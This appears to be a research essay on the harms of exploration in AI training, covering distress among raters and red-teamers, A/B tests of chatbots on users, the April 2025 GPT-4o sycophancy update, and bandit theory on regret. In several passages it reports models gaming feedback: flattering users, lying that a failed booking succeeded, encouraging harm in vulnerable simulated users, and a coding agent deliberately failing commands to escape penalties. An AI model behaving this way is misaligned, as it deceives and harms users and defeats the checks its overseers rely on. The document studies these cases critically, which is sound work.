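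*HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tests the effect of text by itself more cleanly. It asked 80 South Koreans, few of whom had moderated before, to decide which of 100 news comments to delete, half of them hateful. Participants rated their mood before and after on a scale from −24 to +24. Those who read the comments unaltered took 18 minutes on average, and their mood fell from 12 to about 2. Nobody read only harmless comments, so boredom and tiredness may explain part of the fall, but the hateful comments probably contributed.

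Those comments came from real people who meant them, but text from a model can also hurt people in the short term. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants' distress rose greatly even though they knew that the words came from a chatbot. Knowing that nobody meant an insult may still soften it. How often model text makes raters ill is unknown, because the published surveys of raters seem to include no clinical measure. The moderators' rates are probably too high for ordinary rating, in which most outputs are harmless, but may be closer to the truth for raters who work full-time on toxic material.

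### What lowers the harm

Few data workers in the United States have much protection. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 62% said that their employer offered no mental-health support. Another 22% had access to online therapy, 11% had paid "wellness time", and 1% had a cap on time spent on sensitive content. The survey grouped search raters, model evaluators, moderators and others together, so it gives no separate figures for people who explore a model. The organizers recruited through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted more discontented workers.

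One interview shows how pay can push red-teamers towards harm. A former worker on Outlier, a platform belonging to the data company Scale AI, described having two hours to make a model misbehave. If the model didn't misbehave, the worker earned nothing for the time. A worker who stopped because the material had become upsetting would also have earned nothing.

Developers can try to make the material less distressing. Studies of image moderation have found that greyscale and blurring reduce moderators' negative feelings without making them less accurate. Text is harder to obscure because a rater has to read a response to judge it, while violence is often recognizable in a blurred photograph. Park and colleagues looked for a text equivalent. They hid the target of the insult for one group and replaced offensive words with milder ones for another. Another group saw text with both changes but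 could click to reveal the original.

| Version of the comments | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Mood before | Mood after | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.94 | 12.00 | 1.95 | 18 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 10.65 | 2.70 | 18 |
| Words softened | 3.66 | 10.35 | 0.20 | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 10.35 | −0.30 | 25 |

All three changes made the comments seem less hateful, but none significantly improved mood or reduced fatigue compared with the unaltered text. Three quarters of those asked about the softened wording thought it had protected them. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Softening would also cause a problem in feedback training, because the rater would judge a milder response than the one the model gave, and the reward model would learn from that judgment.

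Counselling has a mixed record. Moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower. A survey like this can miss a real benefit if the most distressed moderators are the most likely to seek help. Workers who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, so an employer that offers counselling also has to convince them that it won't hear what they say in sessions.

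*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which gave them resilience training during paid hours. On a scale from 10 to 50, their secondary trauma averaged about 21 in the first three months and was about the same after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose by about one point on a similar scale, a small effect. These results are encouraging for people who review highly graphic material, but they don't show that the training worked, because there was no untrained group for comparison. TaskUs also screens applicants for resilience, and the researchers all work for the company. Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey, and some of the others may have left because the job was making them ill.

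Breaks do not always help either. In a study cited by Savio and colleagues, experienced moderators reported more stress after being shown cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. Evidence on limits to working time is indirect. In the survey by Zhang, Amores and colleagues, people who worked longer without interruption slept worse (correlation 0.43). Spence and DeMarco recommend mandatory breaks and rotation between kinds of content. They say both have reduced distress in other high-exposure jobs, but do not say by how much.

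For some measures, the only evidence is workers' opinions. In a survey by Zhang, Amores and colleagues, workers rated automatic warnings 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness. One red-teamer preferred to send a model prompts from a prepared list because not having written them was reassuring. Such a list might reduce guilt at little cost, though the red-teamer would still have to read the model's answers.

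The case for cutting raters' daily exposure is stronger than the case for any treatment afterwards, though both rest on surveys rather than trials. Cutting exposure may require the developer to change how it explores, whereas a welfare programme can run alongside any training method.

### Injury claims in court

Moderators have had some success claiming compensation. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to the job, and a settlement by Meta over psychological injuries from graphic content.

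The closest case from AI training is *Schuster v. Scale AI*, in the federal court for Northern California. According to All Global News' *Scale AI Faces Third Worker Lawsuit in a Month*, six people who worked through Outlier filed it on 17 January 2025. They say they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and child abuse without adequate psychological support, which would make it a case about red-teaming. The National Law Review reports that they are claiming for depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury on behalf of a class of workers. The court was still considering these allegations when that account appeared.

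Data companies have also been sued over other issues. Gazetteer SF reported in May 2025 that Scale AI had faced several suits over pay. Bindley (2026), in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor, another supplier of human feedback, after a data breach.

About a fifth of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey were independent contractors, who have no workers' compensation insurance in the United States. An employee with a work-related injury can usually claim this insurance without proving fault. A contractor generally has to sue and show that the outputs caused the harm and that the company should have prevented it. Companies therefore bear little of the cost when training harms contractors, and have less financial reason to prevent that harm.

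## When users are the test subjects

Users may act on a model's answers, so exploration can harm them in ways that mostly don't affect raters, such as by giving them bad advice or encouraging them to do something dangerous. Developers explore on users in three ways. They run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a model and compare the results. They train on user reactions such as a thumbs-up. Some also keep training a released model on live use, replacing it several times a day.

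### How release becomes exploration

An A/B test is a trial whose arms are candidate models. OpenAI gives a promising candidate to a small number of users, then looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two responses shown side by side, and how much they use the product (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on Meta's A/B tests of ten successive versions of its chatbot.

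Han and colleagues also took the second route. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a response with a heart, called a Love reaction, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and then trained a chatbot to earn them. Training on past reactions exposes nobody to anything new, because users have already read those responses. Exploration begins when the developer releases the resulting model to see how people react.

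Another Meta project trained a model on user feedback without that step. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users repeated an unmet request and gave some feedback. A Llama model used this feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, and the researchers trained on the rewrites. The people in those conversations never saw the new model's attempts. But Jin and colleagues want future models to learn from continual exchanges with users, and *Position* (2026) argues that a deployed system that largely ignores its reward signal will indefinitely perform worse than it could.

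Cursor, which makes programming tools, already trains this way. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a method that adjusts the model based on how well its own suggestions succeed. After each adjustment, the earlier suggestions are from a different version of the model, so the company has to release the new version to get usable data. Each such step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson et al. call this approach unusual, since most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

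Their simplified example of the reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best to stay silent when the chance is below 25%. The penalty is there because unwanted suggestions distract people. Training of this kind therefore does put a price on one small harm to users, and it charges that price while the model is still learning. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

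Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs automated tests to catch versions that have become markedly worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

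OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the balance between them shapes the result. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account three days later, it also pointed to changes in how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

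Three kinds of evidence were available before release. Offline tests, which involve no users, looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that a version known internally as HH did best of several candidates in the A/B test. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day.

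OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to HH's over-the-top validation and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI launched the update because users in the test had liked it.

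The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

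OpenAI withdrew the update and went back to a version from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version. Some users still grew attached to the model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI decided to retire it in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among the remaining users, though only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day. People can value a model that is bad for them, so their approval is weak evidence that it does no harm.

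### What a stopping rule would have caught

Clinical trials usually have a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending the trial early if a treatment proves harmful or clearly better. The effect of such a rule on OpenAI's A/B test would have depended on what it measured. HH was winning on the company's measures, so under a rule based on them, OpenAI might have ended the test early and given HH to everyone sooner.

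Some of those measures may even rise when users are harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused those outcomes, or lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but a company that treats users returning daily as success can't tell which.

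A rule that counted severe harm would have been hard to apply because such harm is rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose this is the usual rate and a new version raises it by half. With 10,000 users on each version, we would expect 7 cases on the old version and 10 or 11 on the new, and a standard significance test would detect the difference only about one time in eight. With 100,000 users on each, we would expect 70 and 105 cases, and the test would detect the difference about three times in four. These detection rates assume that the signs appear during the test and that someone is looking for them. At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for psychological distress.

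The flattery itself was much more common, so a rule could easily have caught it. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. If a new version endorsed 15% of bad ideas instead of 10%, a thousand test conversations with each version would usually show the increase. OpenAI could have run those conversations without involving users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

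The testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had before the release, so a rule that let them block a launch would have stopped it. The company has since promised something similar, saying it will hold back a model over such concerns even when A/B results look good. It also proposed an earlier test phase with volunteer users.

### Approval from a vulnerable minority

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported simulations of how training on users' approval could affect a model. The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until approval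 stopped rising.

In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of going. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them.

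Not every user would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. Each conversation began with some background about the user, which suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that everyone else was independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to treat them differently without being told to, because doing so earned the most approval and the background text was enough to tell the groups apart. The effect persisted when the text no longer described anyone as gullible.

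This kind of harm is easy to miss in an average. Suppose approval rises from 20% to 90% among the targeted 2% of users and stays the same among everyone else. Overall approval goes up by 1.4 percentage points, and an A/B test would show a modest success. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the harm. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

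The attempted remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced its lie about a successful booking with subtler attempts to discourage the user from taking the trip.

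Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies, or whether a model could identify them from what they type. They said they didn't use real people because of the cost and possible ethical issues. In giving the second reason, they count harm during training, even when the experiment might help later users. They also point out that raters are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it.

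### What happened with real users

Meta's experiment with Love reactions is the closest test on real people so far. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted Love reactions. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
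|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million responses. Part of it came from the model learning to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Its tone also became more cheerful.

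Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People who turn to a chatbot for company may be more dependent on it than others, so the kind of targeting Williams and colleagues found would matter most in these conversations. Han and colleagues did not look for such targeting or measure users' wellbeing. Their result confirms that models learn to game real users' approval, at least in a mild form, but does not show whether models would learn to single out vulnerable people.

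Both trained versions scored worse than the baseline on helpfulness and safety in offline tests, yet each still answered at least a million prompts from real users. This also matters ethically, because a doctor running a clinical trial would find it hard to claim equipoise (real uncertainty about which treatment is better) if the new treatment already looked worse on two of the three outcomes.

Cursor has seen similar gaming in Composer. Its training originally discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected both. They argue that it is harder to cheat real users, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. That seems right for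 programming, where users soon find out whether the code runs. The argument is much less convincing for flattery, because a flattered user gets no error message and may enjoy the reply.

### Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm

OpenAI also faces many lawsuits from people who say that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, suicide attempts or mental illness. These lawsuits are separate from the April update, and in some cases the dates rule out a connection. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents are suing, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the update.

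*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits against OpenAI by state attorneys general on 14 October 2026, along with four by individuals in San Francisco. One of those four concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring them. The group and its partners had already filed a dozen others, many of which California's courts have combined into one proceeding. Florida sued in June, and a federal judge later returned that case to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared, it was still unclear whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible.

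None of the reported claims seems to depend on whether a user was in an A/B test or used an experimental version of the model. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, which is a complaint about what it sold to everyone. Iowa's separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents comes closest, but Bernard and Hendrix discuss it alongside agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes, rather than candidate chatbots tested on the public.

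### Would an untested rollout be better?

The standard defence of A/B tests is that companies change their products all the time, and that without a test everyone gets the change at once. This defence became prominent after an experiment at Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own, by 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to change users' moods with no consent beyond its terms of service.

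Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, argued that much of this outrage was misplaced. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected users' moods. People accept such a practice when a company imposes it on everyone, but object when the company tries an alternative on some of them to learn which is better. Meyer called this the "A/B illusion". In later experiments by Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), many people disapproved of testing two policies against each other even when they would have accepted either one for everybody.

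The defence is sound if the test can detect the harm. Let $N$ be the number of users, $f$ the share in the test, and $q$ the chance that the test stops a harmful update. The expected number exposed is

$$fN + (1-q)(1-f)N.$$

With 500 million users, 1% of them in the test and a 90% chance of detecting the harm, the expected number of users exposed is about 55 million, against 500 million with no test. If the test can't detect the harm, $q$ is zero and all 500 million are exposed. OpenAI's A/B test was close to that case, because it measured whether people liked the model, and they liked being flattered. It may have been worse than no test, since the company overruled the testers because of its good result.

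Meyer's argument also assumes that each option would be acceptable for everyone. That was plausible for Facebook's feed, but the argument can't justify trying a version that would be wrong to release. The developer can also keep the old model while it runs more offline tests or recruits volunteers, so an untested rollout isn't the only alternative to the experiment. Linnet Taylor, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), accepts that release is an experiment on the public but draws the opposite conclusion, that regulators should scrutinize releases as experiments too.

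Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, offer a way to weigh such choices. They suggest that a team pick the test $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) = \mathbb{E}[\text{information}] - \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}_j] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected amount and each weight $w_j$ reflects how much one kind of harm matters, such as injury or loss of privacy. This puts harm to the people in the test directly into the objective. They intend it as a guide to thinking, because teams have to forecast every term and choose the weights themselves. They also warn that the expected harm is an average, so two tests can score the same when one mildly annoys everybody and the other badly hurts a few. With a model that behaves well towards 98% of its users, a developer would have to count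 the harm to the other 2% separately to see it at all.

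## Learning the best option versus sparing the people in the test

Bubeck and colleagues contrast a severe disease, where regret during the test counts, with a skin cream, where only the chosen formula does. The difference matters because, as they proved, a rule that does very well by the people in a test can't also be the best at finding the best arm, at least when the test is large enough.

### Why sparing people slows learning

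The theorem concerns tests with yes-or-no results, such as recovery, and at least three arms whose success rates all differ and are all below 100%. Suppose that, whatever the success rates, a rule keeps the expected cumulative regret after $n$ patients below $C\,\varepsilon(n)$. Here $\varepsilon(n)$ is some function of $n$, and the constant $C$ may depend on the success rates. Then for any set of success rates, there is some ordering of the arms for which

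$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the second best, and $D$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. A smaller $\varepsilon(n)$ is a stronger promise to the people in the test, and it raises the minimum simple regret on the right.

The proof relies on the possibility that the best treatment fails at first by chance. Suppose three treatments work for 50%, 40% and 30% of patients. If the first treatment never worked, the 40% treatment would be the best, and each patient given the first would add 0.4 to the regret. A rule that keeps regret low in every situation therefore has to soon drop a treatment that has only failed. But the 50% treatment will sometimes fail with all its first patients too, and the rule will then drop it before later patients can show that it works.

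The doctors could still guess that this treatment is the best. To show that guessing doesn't help, the proof uses cases in which the 30% treatment has also only failed. The results for the two treatments then look the same, so a guess that is right would be wrong if their success rates were swapped. Both treatments fail every time in about one in 190 tests if each gets five patients, and in about one in 36,000 if each gets ten.

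The best rules for sparing patients keep cumulative regret to the order of $\ln n$. One of them, the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), gives each patient the treatment with the highest plausible success rate, which is the observed rate plus a margin that shrinks as more patients get that treatment. With $\varepsilon(n)=\ln n$, the exponential in the theorem becomes $n^{-D}$, so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of $n$. If $D$ were 1, doubling the number of patients would halve the minimum simple regret.

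Equal allocation eventually does much better. If doctors give each treatment to $m$ patients and recommend the one with the best record, the simple regret is at most

$$\sum_{i}\Delta_i\,\exp\!\left(-m\,\Delta_i^2\right),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how far arm $i$ falls short of the best. With three arms and a shortfall of 0.1, the exponential factor is 0.036 after 1,000 patients and 0.0013 after 2,000.

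### What sparing patients costs in an ordinary trial

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated the trade-off at a realistic size. Each trial had 148 patients and compared a standard treatment that works for 30% of patients with a new one that works for 50%. They ran 10,000 trials under each of several rules for assigning patients to treatments. With equal randomization, a trial of this size has a power of about 80%, where power is the chance that the final statistical test detects a real difference.

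This version of Thompson sampling is tempered. It raises the probabilities to a power that increases from zero to one half during the trial, so the odds of assigning each option start equal and shift slowly.

Another rule uses the Gittins index, a number that combines how well a treatment has done with how much there is still to learn about it. The index is the success rate at which a planner would be indifferent between that treatment and one whose rate is known exactly. The planner is assumed to want as many successes as possible and to value each patient 1% less than the one before. An untried treatment has an expected success rate of 0.5 but an index of 0.87, and the difference is the value of learning. A treatment with one success in three patients has an index of 0.67, slightly above the 0.65 of a treatment with five successes in ten, because the planner knows less about the first treatment.

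Each patient gets the treatment with the highest index. Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that this gives the highest discounted total of successes when the line of patients never ends. Learning counts only if it helps a later patient, so the rule doesn't collect evidence just to convince an outsider.

| Rule | Power | Patients on the better treatment | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 0.809 | 50% | 59.17 |
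| Tempered Thompson sampling | 0.795 | 69% | 64.85 |
| Gittins index | 0.364 | 86% | 70.21 |
| Always the current leader | 0.228 | 78% | 67.75 |
| Everyone on the better treatment | – | 100% | 74.00 |

Tempered Thompson sampling gains nearly six successes and loses only 1.4 percentage points of power, though this slightly understates the drawback because the false positive rate also rose, from 5.2% to 6.6%. The Gittins index gains 11 successes but loses more than half the power, because only 19 patients on average receive the worse treatment, too few for a precise comparison. Always choosing the treatment that is currently ahead produces fewer successes and less power than the Gittins index, so some exploration helps even the patients in the trial.

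The Gittins index rarely favours the wrong treatment, despite its low power. It abandoned the better one in only 0.35% of trials, compared with 17% for always choosing the leader. Doctors who gave each treatment to 74 patients and recommended the one with more successes would be wrong roughly 0.6% of the time. The index's low power therefore does little harm when the aim is to choose well, but it makes the choice much harder to prove to others. This problem divided doctors after the trials of ECMO, a form of life support, in newborn babies.

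A developer choosing between two candidate models may only need to pick the better one, but a developer that has to show its new model is no more harmful than the old one also needs statistical power. The Gittins index would also exaggerate the improvement, because it tends to drop a treatment after an unlucky run and so underestimates that treatment's success rate.

These rules suit feedback training better than medicine in one respect, because they need each result before the next assignment. Villar and colleagues expect that to be possible in only a few kinds of trial, but a rater's choice is available immediately.

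### Where the conflict weakens

When a trial compares more than two treatments, a rule for assigning patients can both spare patients and help researchers learn more. Villar and colleagues also simulated trials with 423 patients and four treatments. The standard treatment and two new ones worked for 30% of patients, and a third new one worked for 50%.

| Rule | Power | Patients on the best treatment | Successes |
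|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 0.814 | 25% | 148.0 |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 0.884 | 53% | 172.2 |
| Gittins index | 0.428 | 83% | 198.3 |
| Controlled Gittins | 0.925 | 64% | 182.1 |
| Everyone on the best treatment | – | 100% | 211.5 |

Equal randomization puts half the patients on the two new treatments that are no better than the standard one. Thompson sampling moves many of them to the best treatment, which improves their chances and makes the comparison between that treatment and the standard one more precise. Villar and colleagues' controlled Gittins rule reserves one patient in four for the standard treatment and uses the Gittins index to assign the rest. It had the highest power of all the rules they tried in this setting and still produced 34 more successes than equal randomization.

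Feedback training is usually more like the trial with four treatments than the one with two. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, for instance, the model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt. When most options are poor, sparing people from them and learning efficiently largely go together.

Bubeck and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they simulated 20 arms. In tests of moderate length, UCB recommended better arms than equal allocation did, because it soon concentrated on the promising ones. Equal allocation must eventually overtake UCB, but by then the simple regret is usually too small for a computer to register. Bubeck and colleagues therefore advise reading their theorem as a statement only about the long run.

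If the experimenter recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often the test used it, the expected simple regret equals the expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. Under this method, a rule that reliably treats its participants well can't, on average, lead to a terrible recommendation.

*Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on designing A/B tests, draws a stronger conclusion. Its method mixes equal allocation with regret minimization, and the loss after the test shrinks at the best possible rate whatever the mixture. The apparent conflict with the theorem probably arises because the two results use different criteria. The theorem fixes the arms and lets the test grow, whereas a worst-case guarantee also has to cover arms so similar that a test of the given size can barely separate them. For such arms, equal allocation and UCB both have a simple regret of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic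 factors and the number of arms.

Using more information about the participants can also help. *Active Inference with People* (2026) simulated experiments in which the best treatment could depend on a participant's group. In one of its two settings, a method that took the group into account when deciding what to learn had lower regret during the test than Thompson sampling, and lower regret afterwards than a rule designed for choosing the final policy. The result depended on suitable starting assumptions.

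### The best available compromises

Since no rule is best for both aims, researchers have tried to map the frontier, meaning the combinations in which a rule can improve on one aim only by doing worse on the other. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, worked out the constants. They consider rules whose chance of recommending the wrong arm is at most $e$ in every problem where results lie between 0 and 1 and the best arm leads by at least $\Delta$. In the hardest of these problems, the cumulative regret of such a rule is at least

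$$\frac{K-1}{8\Delta}\,\ln\frac{1}{4e}.$$

With ten arms and a lead of 0.1, an error rate of 1% means losing at least 36 successes during the test, and a rate of 0.1% means losing at least 62. A longer test doesn't remove this loss. The paper's rule, a form of UCB with one setting that widens or narrows the margin, comes close to this minimum loss in some cases. A wider margin sends more people to arms that few have tried, which makes errors rarer and regret higher.

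Yang, Tan and Jin (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, instead fix the permitted chance of error and ask how little regret a test can incur before it stops. Regret is lowest when the test uses each worse arm only as often as needed to rule it out and gives the remaining trials to the best arm. With two arms whose success rates are 99% and 1%, equal allocation incurs about 3.5 times as much regret as this method, in the limit of very small error rates. However, this method makes the test longer, because extra results from the best arm add less and less to the comparison.

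In a clinical trial, needing a larger sample is a modest drawback, since the extra patients get the best treatment and add no regret. For raters, the drawback could be large. Suppose 1% of the better policy's outputs are harmful to read, compared with 3% of the worse policy's. A test with 100 outputs from each policy exposes raters to four harmful outputs on average. A test with 60 outputs from the worse policy and 400 from the better one has 40% less regret but exposes raters to 5.8 harmful outputs, which is 45% more. Yang and colleagues mention a related problem that fits rating better, in which every arm has its own cost, including the best one.

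In *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification*, Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues (2019) studied the tension between low regret and a quick decision in A/B tests. Their regret bound for splitting users equally until one version wins is twice their bound for UCB, but UCB has no guaranteed decision time. Their rule can be adjusted between these two methods, so a company can choose how much longer to run a test in order to put fewer users on the worse version.

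Accepting slightly more regret can make a test much shorter. In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) simulated a variant of Thompson sampling with six arms and a population of 100 million people. The variant draws a leader and a challenger, much as double Thompson sampling does, but tries only one of them, choosing the leader with a fixed probability. Lowering that probability from near one made the test far shorter and had almost no effect on total regret, which here includes regret for everyone who gets the winning arm after the test.

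### Which side raters and users are on

In the skin-cream case, the test ends before anyone buys the cream, and trying a poor formula costs about as much as trying a good one. Bubeck and colleagues started from programs that play the board game Go, which have the second feature. Such a program simulates many moves before making one, and simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, so it needn't avoid bad moves during the search. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) describes methods built for simple regret as "free to explore as much as possible".

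Raters may finish their work before the model's release, but the outputs they read often differ in how much harm they do. A graphic account of an assault, for example, distresses its reader more than a dull one does. If one of the cream formulas burned the skin, the harm would matter even though sales hadn't started. The separation between training and release therefore can't by itself justify the view of Liu and colleagues that the quality of the responses shown to paid annotators is unimportant. The outputs would also have to be about equally distressing to read, which is roughly true of answers to arithmetic problems. Using a simulated rater is like the case of the Go program, because nobody reads the outputs. Rating violent or hateful content is much closer to the disease case.

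Users in an A/B test are closer to the patients in the disease case. But the company then releases one version to everyone, so the final choice matters too. How much it matters depends partly on how many people will use the product. Theorists still work on both forms of the problem. *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (2026) adds up the rewards from the test and from the period after it, while *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) evaluates an experiment only by the policy chosen at the end.

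A model that learns continually from live use, like Cursor's, has no separate final phase. Each user both tests the current version and depends on it, so cumulative regret covers everybody and the contrast between the disease and the cream no longer applies.

But low regret protects users only if the reward measures their welfare. Thompson's rule can spare patients because it tracks whether each patient got better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists website design as a typical application, with visitors' clicks as the payoff. In OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic candidate, HH, a rule that minimized regret on the company's measures would have given HH to more users during the test.

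### Separating information from harm

Unlike a patient's outcome, a rater's choice doesn't record the harm done in obtaining it. The output the model learns most from may also be the worst one to read, and a single number can't record both. This difficulty already appears in an example from Zhong and colleagues, in which an imaginary company has ten candidate vaccines and enough money for 1,000 tests. The company wants to find the most effective vaccine and to protect participants from side effects, but each test yields only one reward to cover both.

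Subtracting harm from the reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose raters are comparing answers to a request for an accurate history of a massacre. If the developer subtracts the rater's distress from an answer's score, the model learns to give later users a vaguer history than they asked for. If the developer leaves the distress out of the score, the exploration rule doesn't account for it either.

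The developer therefore needs two signals. One is the rater's judgment of which answer is better for the person who asked, and the other is a measure of how harmful the answers were to read. Writing $h_t$ for the harm to the reader in round $t$, the developer could look for the way of exploring that minimizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r_n] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm during training. With $\lambda=0$, only the final policy counts, as with the cream. If the harm in each round is simply the shortfall from the best arm, the sum is the cumulative regret, as with the disease. In every other case, the developer has to measure harm separately.

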